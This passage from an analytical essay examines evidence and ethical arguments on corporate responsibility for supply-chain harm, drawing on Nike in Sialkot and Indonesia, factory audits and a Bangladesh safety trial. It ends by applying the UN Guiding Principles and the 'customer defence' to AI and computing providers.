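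Joining was voluntary. According to the text that the ILO published, a manufacturer that joined had to:

1. register every contractor, every stitching location and every stitcher, with proof that each stitcher was over 14;
2. open all those locations to unannounced inspection;
3. set up its own monitoring department under a senior manager;
4. let an independent body check the results and publish reports;
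5. help to move children out of stitching and into education.

Nike and the other brands did not sign the agreement, although their trade associations had started the initiative. The manufacturers agreed to pay for the new stitching buildings and at least $250,000 towards independent monitoring. The American soccer industry's trade body gave $100,000. The companies that sold the balls to consumers paid very little of the cost, even though retail sales of Sialkot's balls were about $1 billion a year.

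The Atlanta Agreement was also narrower than what trade unions had obtained a few months earlier. In September 1996 FIFA, football's world governing body, had adopted a labour code that covered pay, safety and the right to organise as well as child labour. The sporting-goods industry disliked the code, and the International Labor Rights Fund says that nobody ever put it into effect because of the Atlanta Agreement.

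Poos explains how the programme worked in practice. Exporters had to move 25% of their stitching into registered centres by March 1998, 50% by September and all of it by March 1999, a deadline that later slipped to October. Each morning an ILO inspection team received a list of at least 20 centres and visited five or six. The ILO also checked for hidden work by multiplying the number of registered stitchers by 3.5 balls a day and comparing the result with each exporter's actual exports. If a firm shipped far more balls than its registered stitchers could sew, somebody else was sewing them, though the check could not identify who or where.

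### What later visitors found

The International Labor Rights Fund, a campaign group in the United States, published the first outside check in February 1999. A Lahore group, the Association of Network for Community Empowerment, did the fieldwork between August and October 1998. It picked 23 village stitching centres at random and found children in eight. Because the sample was small, the true share of centres with children could plausibly have been anywhere from a fifth to a little over half. The researchers had a history of activism on child welfare, but the random selection makes it harder to argue that they picked the worst centres.

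Their interviews helped explain why official monitors might find fewer children. The monitors lived locally, and villagers said employers often heard they were coming and hid the children. Adults also said that it was the slow season, that children were more likely to work in the centres at peak times, and that some stitching had moved to homes, which monitors could not enter. These accounts are second-hand and cannot show how often any of this happened.

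In its own review in November 1998, the ILO counted 163 children found in the centres since monitoring began. That total covers a year of repeated visits to 379 centres, so it does not contradict the finding of children in eight of 23 centres. The ILO also conceded that only half of Sialkot's manufacturers had joined, and that half of those still sent some work to homes.

A year later Poos reported a great improvement. By then 53 exporters had joined, there were more than 600 centres, and inspectors had found almost no children in six months. Poos also stated that no child worked in any centre, monitored or not, but this went beyond what the sources could support. These were largely the programme's staff, local organisations and a Save the Children study. They disagreed about where the children had gone. Some thought that few had taken other jobs, while others suspected that many were stitching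 at home for firms outside the agreement or doing the more dangerous work of making surgical instruments.

The clearer finding was that women lost work and pay. Before the programme, they stitched three or four balls a day at home for 20 to 25 rupees each. Sixteen months after the programme began, Save the Children found that their work had fallen by 25 to 50% and their rate to 10 to 12 rupees a ball, and that stitching families ate fewer meals a day. Many women could not leave home to work in a centre. A fall in demand for footballs caused some of the loss, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from the programme's.

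By 2006, Pakistan's Independent Monitoring Association for Child Labor had taken over the inspections. A reporter who joined an inspection saw no children and said the workers were used to the visits (Scott 2006, *Reporters on the Job*). The association had 12 monitors and tried to reach each of 3,000 centres every six weeks. To do this, each monitor would have had to visit about seven centres a day, six days a week, while whole ILO teams had managed five or six a day.

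Workplace visits can confirm that children are still working but cannot rule it out, because visitors may come in the wrong month or after a warning. Learning how many children still stitched footballs required repeating the 1996 survey, which none of these follow-up studies did. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Elimination of Child Labor in the Soccer Ball Industry in Sialkot, Pakistan* credits the programme with withdrawing 9,532 children by 2004, more than the estimated 7,000 at the start. Either the first estimate was too low or new children kept starting work.

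In 2010 the International Labor Rights Forum, as the Fund was by then called, published a report based on interviews that it and local groups had conducted in 2009 with 218 workers in seven supply chains. About 70% were casual workers, more than half earned less than the legal minimum wage, and 81% of those who answered had not heard of any code of conduct. The report concluded that child labour had fallen in Sialkot but persisted in home stitching. Only 15 of the 218 worked at home, all of them women in one company's chain, so the survey is much better evidence about adults' pay than about child labour.

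### Nike leaves Saga Sports

On 20 November 2006 Nike announced it would stop ordering from Saga, which had opened the model centre ten years earlier. Saga had also helped design the Atlanta Agreement. Khurshid Soofi, who signed it for the manufacturers, was Saga's listed contact in 1999.

Nike (2006) explained that a six-month investigation had found Saga sending Nike balls to homes without permission, and that employees had complained of harassment, unfair dismissal and wrong pay. Nike had agreed detailed plans with Saga's managers and adjusted its orders to give them time to make the changes, but conditions grew worse. An unannounced audit by the Fair Labor Association, an American monitoring group, had found similar violations. Nike said that home stitching carried the risk of underage work, but did not say it had found children. Siegmann reports that the audit confirmed child labour,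 and The Christian Science Monitor's *Nike's dilemma* mentions two children whom monitors found in a subcontractor's home that May.

Critics in Sialkot accepted that Saga had done wrong but thought Nike should have stayed to fix the problem. Nasir Dogar, who ran the monitoring association, asked whether the offence warranted leaving. Others pointed out that Adidas kept its own monitoring staff in the city, while Nike worked through a buying agent. Nike also had more leverage than in 1997, when a critic conceded that it was not the main customer of its football contractor in Pakistan. By 2006, Nike accounted for 70% of Saga's work.

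Still, Nike had a serious argument for leaving. The Atlanta programme could not punish anyone, and a code of conduct means little if a supplier can break its promises for years and keep its orders. Some observers doubted that this was Nike's real motive, because machine-stitched balls from China and Thailand were displacing hand-stitched ones anyway. The available evidence does not show whether they were right.

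Siegmann briefly visited Sialkot ten months after the announcement, saw one closed centre and the new factory, and interviewed former Saga workers, staff of a Pakistani labour institute and the managers of Nike's new supplier, Silver Star. Saga had employed about 8,000 people, and Silver Star had 850. Silver Star's managers said they had hired two-thirds of Saga's workers, which is impossible unless they meant only the staff of Saga's main factory. Observers thought 10% was more realistic.

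Siegmann concludes that most of the 8,000 lost their jobs and became unemployed. The job losses are well supported, but nobody had yet counted how many workers found other work. In some areas rival exporters took on stitchers, while in others there was no other work, and some workers said the local rate per ball had dropped.

Women lost the most when Nike moved from Saga to Silver Star. Saga's 13 centres had been up to 70 kilometres from the city, near women's homes, whereas Silver Star did everything in one factory on the edge of Sialkot. About 80% of the women's jobs disappeared, based on a comparison of the two suppliers that leaves out any work women found elsewhere. Nike had left Saga to avoid work in homes, but as a result one woman whom Siegmann interviewed moved from a Saga sub-centre to a workshop in a home, where she stitched for another exporter at a slightly better rate.

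Moving orders elsewhere also did not guarantee that children stayed out of the work. Nike said in 2006 that it would rely on existing suppliers in China and Thailand. According to the International Labor Rights Forum, a Chinese newspaper reported in 2009 that Wande, an important Nike supplier in China, had sent footballs to rural homes without permission between 2002 and 2007, and that children had stitched some of them. It is unclear whether any of Saga's orders went to Wande.

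### One factory, permanent jobs

When Nike returned to Sialkot in 2007, it required Silver Star to do all its stitching on its own premises, using permanent staff paid by the hour. This ruled out the off-site stitching through which children had entered the work. A computer system recorded who had sewn each ball and when. According to the Carnegie Council, Reebok had taken a similar approach earlier, giving its football contract to a single purpose-built factory with local activists among the monitors.

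The arrangement depended on steady orders. Lund-Thomsen and Coe (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Labor Agency*, interviewed 14 of Silver Star's male workers and held two group discussions in 2008 and 2009. The owner had expected to make about 300,000 balls a month for Nike, but in mid-2009, after the financial crisis, the factory was making 60,000 to 70,000. It laid off 500 to 700 people. Workers said some of them did not get their full compensation, and that the factory had halved the lunch allowance and stopped paying some bonuses. They also said that visiting monitors talked to managers and then left.

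The sample is too small to establish how common these complaints were, though the workers described them in detail, with wage slips. Nike had arranged training sessions on workers' legal rights, where many had learned to check their pay. When it was wrong, they went on strike. Saga's village stitchers had sometimes gone on strike too, but managers had mostly ignored them. At Silver Star, hundreds of people could stop work in the same building, and once they called a television channel. One worker said the management had accepted their demands by noon.

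## Wages and factory conditions after the campaigns: census and audit data

The workers interviewed at Silver Star could describe their own factory, but not whether the campaigns had improved factory jobs in general. Two much larger sets of records help answer that question: the Indonesian government's yearly survey of manufacturing plants, which economists have used to trace wages during the campaigns, and the scores Nike's own inspectors gave its suppliers.

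### Pay in Indonesia, 1990 to 1996

*Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004) uses a survey of Indonesian manufacturers to estimate how anti-sweatshop campaigns affected pay. Indonesian law requires manufacturers with more than 20 employees to answer the survey, which covered about 13,000 firms in 1990. Campaigners had concentrated on textiles, footwear and clothing, and on plants with foreign owners or foreign customers. Harrison and Scorse therefore compared the rise in pay between 1990 and 1996 at foreign-owned and exporting plants in those three industries with the rise at foreign-owned and exporting plants in other industries. This method, difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as general economic growth. They stopped at 1996 because the financial crisis of 1997 made later changes hard to interpret.

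*Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005) gives average annual pay, in 1996 dollars, for production workers, who are mostly unskilled.

| Type of plant | Pay in 1990 | Pay in 1996 | Rise | Workers per plant, 1990 | Workers per plant, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting: textiles, footwear, clothing | $623 | $886 | 42% | 404 | 766 |
| Exporting: other industries | $824 | $905 | 10% | 400 | 297 |
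| Foreign-owned: textiles, footwear, clothing | $756 | $967 | 28% | 738 | 1,127 |
| Foreign-owned: other industries | $1,517 | $1,618 | 7% | 289 | 354 |
| Domestic: textiles, footwear, clothing | $459 | $613 | 34% | 95 | 90 |
| Domestic: other industries | $483 | $661 | 37% | 62 | 62 |

The gap between 42% and 10% overstates the campaigns' effect. Indonesia roughly doubled its minimum wage in real terms in these years, which forced up pay wherever it had been low. Exporters outside the three industries already paid fairly well, so they had less need to raise wages. Domestic plants also raised pay by about a third, though American campaigners mostly ignored them.

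Harrison and Scorse adjusted for how far each plant's 1990 pay had been below the 1996 minimum, and for plant size, capital, productivity and the workers' schooling. After these adjustments, real unskilled wages at the targeted plants still rose 10 to 20% more than at other foreign-owned or exporting plants. The 2005 article compared foreign-owned and exporting plants in the three industries, in districts where activists had concentrated on Nike, Reebok and Adidas contractors, with similar plants elsewhere. Pay rose 20 to 25% more in the activists' districts. The final version, *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), compared targeted regions and sectors before and after the campaigns began, and again found large real wage increases.

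The extra wage growth seems to have come from plants complying with the minimum wage law. In 1995 fewer than 40% of domestically owned plants paid production workers at least the minimum wage on average, compared with 70% of foreign-owned ones. The fine for paying less was about $50, according to the 2004 paper, so the government gave plants little reason to comply. Across all plants, a 1% increase in the gap between old pay and the new minimum raised pay by about 0.5%. At exporting plants in the three industries it raised pay by about 1%, which accounted for all of their additional wage growth. Nike applied the same kind of pressure to pay the minimum in 1997, when it refused three contractors an exemption.

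Nike claimed in 1996 that its workers earned double the minimum wage. The minimum was then nearly $800 a year, and average pay in the survey was $886 at exporting textile, footwear and clothing plants, only about 1.1 times the minimum. In 1990 the ratio was about 1.6. The survey does not identify which plants worked for Nike, and those plants may have paid better than the rest, but paying double the minimum would have been very unusual.

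### What else could have raised wages

Harrison and Scorse tested several other explanations. The difference remained after they adjusted for gains in productivity and better machines. Skilled workers' pay did not rise faster, as it should have if a sales boom had caused the increases. Plants also did not cut benefits to pay for them.

I would still worry about demand for labour.

The targeted exporters nearly doubled their average workforce while other exporters shrank, and they may have had to raise wages to hire that many people. Skilled pay is only a partial test of this explanation, because a shoe factory that doubles in size mostly needs more unskilled workers. The comparison between districts is a better test, but factories may also have competed hardest for labour in the activists' districts.

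Indonesian workers were also putting pressure on their employers. The 2005 article describes a growing number of strikes whose main demand was the legal minimum wage. Strikes and foreign campaigns helped each other, as Cicih Sukaesih's tour of American shoe shops shows, and the survey cannot separate their effects. American publicity alone does not easily explain the timing, since the American press had written little about strikes at Nike's Indonesian contractors before 1996.

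The study is therefore good evidence that some kind of outside pressure raised pay, but weaker evidence about which kind. It has little bearing on the effect of Nike accepting responsibility, because the wage gains came while Nike had a code of conduct but was still using the contractor defence, before Knight's six promises of 1998.

### Jobs and closures

Many economists expected higher wages to cost jobs. Blattman (2010), in *Do anti-sweatshop campaigns reduce employment?*, summed up the answer in Harrison and Scorse's journal article as "No". A reader replied that the article's last page reported job losses across manufacturing from the minimum wage. The two statements are compatible because Harrison and Scorse estimated the effects of the campaigns and of the minimum wage separately.

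The 2010 article found that the campaigns had no significant effect on employment, but it did find lower investment, falling profits and a higher chance of closure at smaller plants. The 2004 paper had also found extra closures, but only among exporters with at least 100 workers. About 10% of all plants closed or left the survey each year, and the rate was 4 to 5 percentage points higher for large exporters in the three industries. The 2004 paper found no link between a plant's wage growth and its closure. Because the closure result shifted from large plants to small ones between versions, it deserves less weight than the wage result, which appears in all three. Total employment held up because the surviving plants grew, but that did not necessarily help the people whose plants had closed.

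Contractors apparently bore at least part of the cost of the wage increases, because profits fell at the Indonesian plants in the survey. Nike could have paid them enough to cover a large rise, since it put labour in developing countries at about 4% of the cost of a $90 shoe in 1998, or at most $3.60.

Estimates of job losses from the minimum wage vary much more. In 2004 Harrison and Scorse estimated a loss of up to 10 percentage points in unskilled employment across manufacturing. Alatas and Cameron, who studied clothing, textile, footwear and leather plants in Greater Jakarta, found no loss at large plants, though small domestic ones may have cut jobs. Powell (2016), in *Sweatshop Regulation*, cited a 35% loss in footwear and apparel from the 2010 article.

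Powell roughly calculated the effect on workers. If the minimum wage doubled, and each 1% increase raised unskilled pay by 0.675%, then 65 of every 100 workers received 67.5% more and 35 lost their jobs. Total pay would rise by only about 9%, even before counting plants that closed or never opened. But Powell's statement that employment "dropped" by 35% is misleading, because textiles, footwear and clothing employed a growing share of Indonesia's unskilled factory workers in these years. The 35% must be an estimate relative to what employment would have been without the increase.

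The effect of the minimum wage is also hard to separate from the effect of the campaigns. Between 1987 and 1995, American groups filed seven petitions asking their government to end Indonesia's trade preferences over labour rights. The petitions were not about wages, but the Indonesian government raised the minimum wage instead of making the broader reforms the groups wanted. Harrison and Scorse therefore concede that their estimate may understate how much activism raised pay. By the same reasoning, activists would be partly responsible for any jobs lost because of the minimum wage.

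### Nike's scores for its own suppliers

The Indonesian survey covers pay but not safety, abuse or the right to organise. Nike's inspections covered more, and Nike gave the results to Locke and colleagues, who analysed them in 2006.

After the leaked Ernst & Young report and other scandals over outside auditors, Nike decided to do its most thorough inspections itself. From 2002 its compliance staff carried out the M-Audit, which took 48 hours over several days and covered more than 80 items on hiring, treatment, communication and pay. A factory that fully complied with the code of conduct would score 100. Nike announced the inspections to factories in advance.

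The first inspections of 575 factories gave an average score of 65, with a range from about 20 to about 90. Shoe, clothing and equipment factories had similar scores, but regions differed more, from 77 in the Americas to 58 in the region that included Indonesia and India. Nike inspected 117 of the factories again, and their average rose from 64 to 70. For the repeat inspections, Nike tended to choose factories that were strategic partners or did more of their work for it, but also factories in countries with weak legal systems. These factories had started at about the same level as the others, so the rise was not simply a result of Nike picking the best ones.

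Nike also gave suppliers a grade from A to D. A local compliance manager decided the grade, using all the inspections and visits to that factory. Locke and colleagues compared the earliest and latest grades of 763 factories:

- 275 factories (36%) had a lower grade, including 20 that fell all the way from A to D.
- 323 (42%) had the same grade.
- 165 (22%) had a higher grade.

The grades of 598 factories, or 78%, stayed the same or fell. This figure makes the results look worse than they were, because it includes factories that kept an A. But clearly more grades fell than rose, and if each letter counts as one point, the average factory lost about a fifth of a grade.

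### Why the two measures disagree

Locke and colleagues suggest that the inspections and the grades measured different things. The M-Audit relied heavily on documents and company records, while the grade reflected a local manager's judgement of how the factory's management behaved. They also suggest that suppliers learned to pass the M-Audit by preparing paperwork and perhaps coaching workers, but did not fool the local staff. Nike's compliance managers supported both explanations in interviews.

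Two other possibilities are less damaging to Nike. Of the 763 factories with repeated grades, Nike inspected only 117 twice, so conditions could have improved in those and worsened elsewhere. Nike's staff may also have become stricter, which could have lowered a factory's grade even if nothing there had changed. They told the researchers that the company had become more demanding over time, and in 2004 it approved only 57% of the new factories it considered.

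If coaching explains the disagreement, the six-point rise mostly reflects better preparation, but conditions may have improved if the cause is stricter grading. The data cannot show which explanation is right. More basically, they cover only Nike suppliers, so there are no similar factories outside the programme to show whether conditions would have been worse without Nike's inspections. Locke and colleagues conclude that monitoring alone produced limited and perhaps mixed results.

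### Two Mexican factories with the same score

*Beyond Corporate Codes of Conduct* (Locke and Romis, 2006) examines what an audit score can miss by comparing two clothing factories in Mexico that made similar products for Nike, followed the same code of conduct and had the same Nike inspectors. Plant A had scored 87 on its latest M-Audit and Plant B 86.

In 2005 Locke and Romis visited the factories and conducted more than 90 interviews with owners, managers, workers, union leaders, campaigners and Nike staff. They found that Plant A's workers were relatively well paid, kept within the legal limit on hours and had a say in the pace and order of their work. Plant B's workers worked longer hours for less money and had little freedom on the job. Locke and Romis attributed the difference to how each factory organised its work and managed its staff.

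A score of 86 was far above Nike's average of 65 and close to the highest any supplier received on its first inspection. If a factory with long hours and low pay could score that well, a rise from 64 to 70 elsewhere could mean very little to the workers. But two factories are too few to show how often this happened, and Locke and Romis picked them partly because they were alike on paper. The comparison is also weaker evidence about causes than about scores, because a manager who is inclined to treat workers decently may also be more willing to reorganise the work.

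### Which suppliers did better

Locke and colleagues also found that first audit scores were higher in countries where the law was stronger, and in smaller factories than in larger ones. Foreign ownership made no clear difference.

Factories that worked only for Nike scored about 9 points lower than those that did almost nothing for Nike, other things being equal, even though one would expect Nike to have the most influence over them. Adjusting for region roughly halved the gap. A large share of a factory's orders gave Nike the power to insist on better conditions, but did not ensure that Nike used that power well. Locke and colleagues suggest that several brands inspecting the same factory may reinforce each other, and compliance managers told them that brands share information informally.

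Visits from Nike staff were associated with higher scores, even when the researchers excluded visits by compliance staff. Visits by production and quality staff were apparently the ones that mattered. In their fieldwork, Locke and colleagues found some of these staff helping suppliers plan work better, which reduced the last-minute overtime that the code of conduct was supposed to prevent. Managers who had trained workers in the new methods also had a reason not to drive them away. But Nike may have sent its production staff more often to factories that were already well run, so the association does not prove that the visits improved anything.

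### A randomised trial in Bangladesh

An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which factories receive help. Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, ran one with 84 garment factories in Bangladesh and published it in Econometrica in 2024. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees made up of workers and managers, but many existed mainly on paper. Boudreau worked with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which North American retailers and clothing brands had set up after the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building killed more than 1,100 people. The Alliance enforced this law at a randomly chosen group of factories, and the others served as a comparison.

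The factories under enforcement complied better with the law and made small gains in safety, with no sign that this led to lower wages or job losses. Because the factories were assigned to groups at random, a boom in orders or better management is unlikely to explain the difference.

The Alliance had leverage that Nike lacked when it acted alone. Its members bought from many of the same factories and had agreed to stop buying from any that the Alliance suspended, so a factory could not easily ignore one customer and keep the others. The trial shows that conditions can improve, at least modestly, when buyers who have already accepted some responsibility also enforce a specific legal duty. It does not measure the Alliance's overall effect, because both groups of factories supplied its members.

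## Arguments about who answers for harm in a supply chain

There is evidence that buyers can improve factories, but whether they have to depends partly on what it means to answer for a harm. A company might deserve blame, owe the victims compensation, or have a duty to help prevent a repeat. Nike's critics usually held it responsible in all three ways, and people who used the contractor defence denied all three. But a company can be responsible in one way and not another, and much of the disagreement about Nike is between people who have different kinds of responsibility in mind.

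### The contractor defence, premise by premise

Written out as an argument, the contractor defence goes like this:

1. The lead firm does not own the factory.
2. It does not employ the workers.
3. It does not control how the factory treats them.
4. The workers chose the job.
5. The local state makes the labour law and should enforce it.
6. So the lead firm does not answer for harm to the workers.

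Nike was right that it neither owned the factories nor employed their workers, but that does not settle whether it was responsible for harm there. A homeowner who offers a roofer too little to cover scaffolding helps to cause a worker's fall, even though she does not own the roofing firm or employ him. Even *Sweatshop opponents morally wrong*, a Minnesota Daily defence of Nike's contractors, described Nike as the indirect employer of some 500,000 people. Whether Nike controlled what happened in the factories matters more than ownership or formal employment.

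Arnold and Bowie (2003), in *Sweatshops and Respect for Persons*, argued that multinational companies are responsible for what their subcontractors and suppliers do, largely because the multinationals have so much more power. Starting from Kant's principle that nobody may use other people merely as a means, they argued that companies owe four duties to the workers who make their goods: to see that factories obey local labour law, to refrain from coercion, to meet minimum safety standards and to pay a living wage.

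Kingston (2026), in *Social Upgrading in Global Supply Chains*, objects that philosophers tend to treat brands as if they employed the workers or could dictate working conditions. Kingston instead describes brands as having "constrained influence". A factory that sews for several brands need not obey any one of them, and a brand usually cannot enter a factory without the managers' consent. Local industry associations may also press their members not to raise pay.

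Nike's record supports each side in places. It could make three Indonesian contractors pay the new minimum wage because they had no other customer. It also gave Saga Sports most of its work but failed to stop the home stitching. A minimum wage is easy to check on a payslip, but nobody at Nike could see who was sewing in a village house. So a buyer's control has to be established for each supplier and each kind of harm.

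Weak control over its suppliers does not excuse a company that could gain more control by acting with others. Kingston concludes that brands should hand some power to third parties through formal agreements, such as the International Accord on factory safety. The randomised trial in Bangladesh provides some evidence that acting together works.

### What the workers' consent shows

Most of the philosophical argument has been about the workers' choice. Ian Maitland helped start it in 1997 with *The Great Non-Debate Over International Sweatshops*, arguing that forcing pay and conditions above the market level would put poor people out of work. Blattman and Dercon challenge some of his claims in a 2017 New York Times article, which the University at Buffalo's *Reading Guide #20* pairs with Maitland's paper.

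Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, stated the case for respecting the choice most carefully:

1. Most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, though from few and poor options.
2. Their choice is strong evidence that they prefer the job to those other options.
3. So taking the job away will probably harm them.
4. The choice is probably also free enough that taking the job away would violate their autonomy.
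5. Other things being equal, it is wrong to harm people or to violate their autonomy.
6. So, other things being equal, it is wrong to take the option of sweatshop work away.

The steps about harm do not require the worker's choice to be free. Zwolinski imagines two kidnappers who each ask their captive which of two meals she would like. One serves the meal she asked for, and the other serves the one she turned down. Neither captive is free, but the second kidnapper does an extra wrong by ignoring what the captive prefers. In the same way, a boycott can wrong a worker even if all her options are bad and the boycotters did not make them so.

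This is a good argument against closing factories, but it gives the contractor defence little help. Zwolinski says it does not show that employers treat their workers well, or even permissibly. It applies to governments, boycotters and others who would remove the job, and leaves people free to persuade workers to refuse the job or to open a better factory and compete for them. A lead firm can use it to ask critics not to shut its suppliers down, but still has to answer for what happens inside them. To defend itself, a company would need Zwolinski's separate doubt that workers have a moral right to better conditions.

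Consent also covers only what a worker knew. At Tae Kwang Vina, the Vietnamese plant in the leaked audit, nobody in the chemical sections had any training in what they were handling. Taking the job was evidence that workers wanted the wage, but hardly that they accepted the risks of the chemicals. For the children who stitched footballs in Pakistan, the argument's steps about autonomy fail almost completely, but its steps about harm still have some force because families in Sialkot ate fewer meals after the stitching work shrank.

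Defenders of sweatshops also ask how hiring poor workers on harsh terms that leave them better off can be worse than not hiring them, which a company is morally free to do. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci 2019) accommodates the intuitions on both sides by arguing that a job can wrongly exploit someone who agrees to it and gains from it, even if outsiders should not prevent it. This puzzle hardly arises for Nike, because it bargained with the factory rather than the workers and could have changed the price or the delivery date without closing any factory.

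Powell and Zwolinski (2012), in *The ethical and economic case against sweatshop labor*, argued that a sweatshop is sometimes justified in breaking local labour law because compliance can cost jobs. They did not defend forced labour. Coakley and Kates (2013), in *The ethical and economic case for sweatshop regulation*, replied that unregulated sweatshops harm workers, whether or not they exploit or coerce them.

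Regulation might help partly because workers cannot always get what they want by choosing separately. Suppose every worker in a town would prefer a ten-hour day at slightly lower pay to a fourteen-hour day. Anyone who insists on ten hours loses the job to somebody who will work fourteen, so they all accept fourteen. A legal limit would give each of them the day they prefer. Accepting the long day shows that they want to keep their jobs, but not that they would vote against the limit.

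Of the four duties, the duty to pay a living wage is the most open to challenge. Sollars and Englander (2007), in *Sweatshops*, argued that a duty to pay above the market rate does not follow even from Kantian premises. Arnold and Bowie (2007), in *Respect for Workers in Global Supply Chains*, replied that several of these criticisms misread them and that the others did not refute their main arguments. Most of the wage gains in Indonesia only brought workers up to the legal minimum, which is below many estimates of a living wage, so they do not settle the dispute. The duty to see that suppliers obey the law is much easier to defend, because Nike had already written it into its contractors' memorandum.

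### Where the state comes in

Some defenders of sweatshops want governments to do less. Zwolinski calls labour laws morally suspect if they price workers out of these jobs. But a company whose excuse is that the state should enforce the law cannot use this argument. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) blames governments that fail to enforce labour standards, including American ones. But she says poor countries have some excuse, because they compete for factories by offering low taxes and light regulation, sometimes in special export zones, and then lack the money to pay for inspectors.

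Indonesia's tiny fine for underpaying workers shows how little a law can do by itself. Blaming the state shows that the state has also failed, but it does not excuse the company. The excuse is especially weak when the company chose the country for its low costs, because weak enforcement helps keep those costs low.

### Blame and connection

Young thinks that people too often hear the claims of anti-sweatshop campaigners as accusations based on what she calls the liability model. This model holds a person or company responsible for harm if their action caused it, they acted voluntarily, and they knew enough about the situation. It works for a manager who beats a worker, but it works badly for the retailer J.C. Penney, because no particular purchase by the company caused a particular worker's unpaid overtime. J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which passed the specifications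 to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who used subcontracted factories and people sewing at home.

Her alternative is the social connection model, under which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares a responsibility to help change it. It differs from liability in five ways:

- Finding one party guilty does not clear the others.
- It questions conditions that people normally accept, such as high unemployment around the factories, and not only departures from them.
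- It looks mainly to preventing future harm, where liability looks to punishing or compensating for past harm.
- Each participant is partly responsible for the outcome, though nobody can measure the parts.
- People can meet the responsibility only by acting together.

Young thinks factory owners who break the law should face punishment. But she thinks blaming companies far up the chain is usually inappropriate, and also unwise, because people who feel accused look for someone else to accuse.

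Nike fits this model less well than she suggests. It had its own staff in the shoe plants, set the specifications, and from January 1997 had an audit describing the chemical exposure at one of them. Those facts meet the usual tests of liability (knowledge and voluntary action), at least for that plant. Nike responded defensively to blame for years, as she would predict, but it changed course in 1998 after a campaign that blamed it by name.

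The claim that only collective action can reduce harm is also too strong. Solvent use at Tae Kwang Vina fell sharply, by Nike's account, without a consumer movement or an agreement among brands. Wages may be different, since a factory that raises them on its own can lose orders to a cheaper one.

One objection to sharing responsibility among everyone is that nobody will know what to do. In a talk summarised by the Carnegie Council, Iris Marion Young gave four guides to who should do more: power, privilege, interest in change, and the ability to organise with others. Nike had the most power. Workers had the strongest interest, and in her view they share the responsibility to act even though they are the victims. American students had little power individually but belonged to universities that bought sweatshirts. These guides help people decide where to put their effort, but a court could not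 use them to determine what Nike owed.

### Cause, contribution and direct link

The United Nations *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set a standard of conduct for all businesses, separate from legal liability, that applies even where the local state fails to meet its own obligations. Under this standard, what a company should do depends on how it is connected to the harm.

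A company *causes* harm through its own conduct, as when a factory locks its fire exits. It should stop and remedy the damage. A company *contributes* to harm when its conduct helps someone else cause it. For example, a brand might double an order a week before the deadline, leaving the factory unable to finish without illegal overtime. The brand should end its contribution, use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm, and help remedy the damage. Harm is *directly linked* to a company when a business partner causes it in connection with the company's goods or services and the company did not contribute. For example, a supplier might secretly send panels out for children to work on at home, against its contract and under no pressure from the brand. The brand should still use its leverage, but the principles do not expect it to provide the remedy.

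Ruggie (2016), the political scientist who led the drafting, stressed in a letter that the direct link extends to every tier of a supply chain. Being four contracts away from the worker is therefore no defence. A company without leverage should try to get some, for instance by offering training or joining with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider leaving, taking into account whether its departure would harm people. When the relationship is essential and has no reasonable substitute, the more severe the abuse, the less time the company can wait for improvement.

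Nike's break with Saga in 2006 shows how much these tests leave to judgement. Nike had used its leverage for months and conditions had worsened, which favoured leaving, but most of Saga's workers then lost their jobs. The principles, which came later, would have required Nike to weigh both, but two careful companies could do that and decide differently.

The most important distinction is between contributing to harm and being directly linked to it, because only companies that cause or contribute to harm owe a remedy. A company therefore has a financial reason to describe itself as merely linked to the harm. The same distinction will matter for data labelling. If technology companies' low prices and tight deadlines push vendors to underpay their workers, as SOMO argues, those companies have contributed to the harm and should help to repair it.

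The United Nations principles explicitly cover clients as well as suppliers. Under the principles, a company with too many business partners to check them all should start with the riskiest. So a company that sells computing or models cannot leave its customers out of its checks, though it is not necessarily to blame for everything they do.

### The customer defence, premise by premise

The customer defence can be set out in the same way:

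1. The customer freely chose the harmful use.
2. The product has many uses, most of them harmless.
3. The seller cannot know which customers will do harm.
4. A rival would have sold it to them anyway.
5. So the seller does not answer for the harm.

The customer's free choice matters, because the person who does the harm usually deserves more blame than the person who supplied the means. But the supplier can be to blame too. A shopkeeper who sells a ladder to a man who has just described the burglary he is planning is also responsible, even though the man acts freely, because the shopkeeper knew the plan. According to the United Nations commentary, the standard for aiding and abetting in international criminal law is knowingly providing practical help that has a substantial effect on the crime.

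Neither defence is consistently stronger. Nike ordered the shoes whose production harmed workers, while a cloud provider does not order its customers to spy on anyone, so the provider's part is usually smaller. However, Nike's workers had at least agreed to a job, and a cloud provider cannot point to any similar consent from the people its customers spy on.

Having many uses is a good reason not to ban a product, but it does little to justify a particular sale. A chip maker can keep selling to hospitals while refusing a buyer it has reason to distrust. The argument from many uses is stronger when the seller can only restrict everyone or no one, because any precaution then also burdens honest customers. For instance, a developer that weakens a model's knowledge of chemistry to hinder poisoners also hinders students.

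Whether a seller can know about misuse depends on the product and on how hard the seller looks. Suppose ten of a provider's 10,000 customers intend harm, and a screening test catches eight of them but also flags 1% of the honest customers. The test will flag about 108 customers, about 100 of them honest. Refusing everyone flagged would be unfair to the honest ones, but the provider can now question 108 customers instead of 10,000, so it cannot say it had no way to find out. It also cannot claim ignorance if it avoided asking. However, a seller that has no contact with the product after delivery may have no way to learn more.

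*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* by Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describes how knowledge about an AI system is split among developers, deployers and users. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them. Deployers often know less about the technology. Users understand their own purposes but may never hear about faults the developer has already found. Some risks appear only when the parts work together, so nobody knows of them beforehand. Everyone in the chain can therefore honestly claim not to have foreseen a harm that the companies could have predicted if they had shared what they knew.

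The remaining argument is that a rival would make the sale anyway. This is a factual claim, and sellers often assume it without evidence. If the harm from a sale is 10 and a rival would supply the same thing 70% of the time, refusing prevents an expected harm of 3. Refusal may also delay the customer or force it to accept a worse product. And the argument cannot excuse all sellers at once. If only three companies make a product, each can truthfully say that the other two would fill the order, although the three together could prevent the sale. The advanced chip trade has few enough sellers for this to be realistic.

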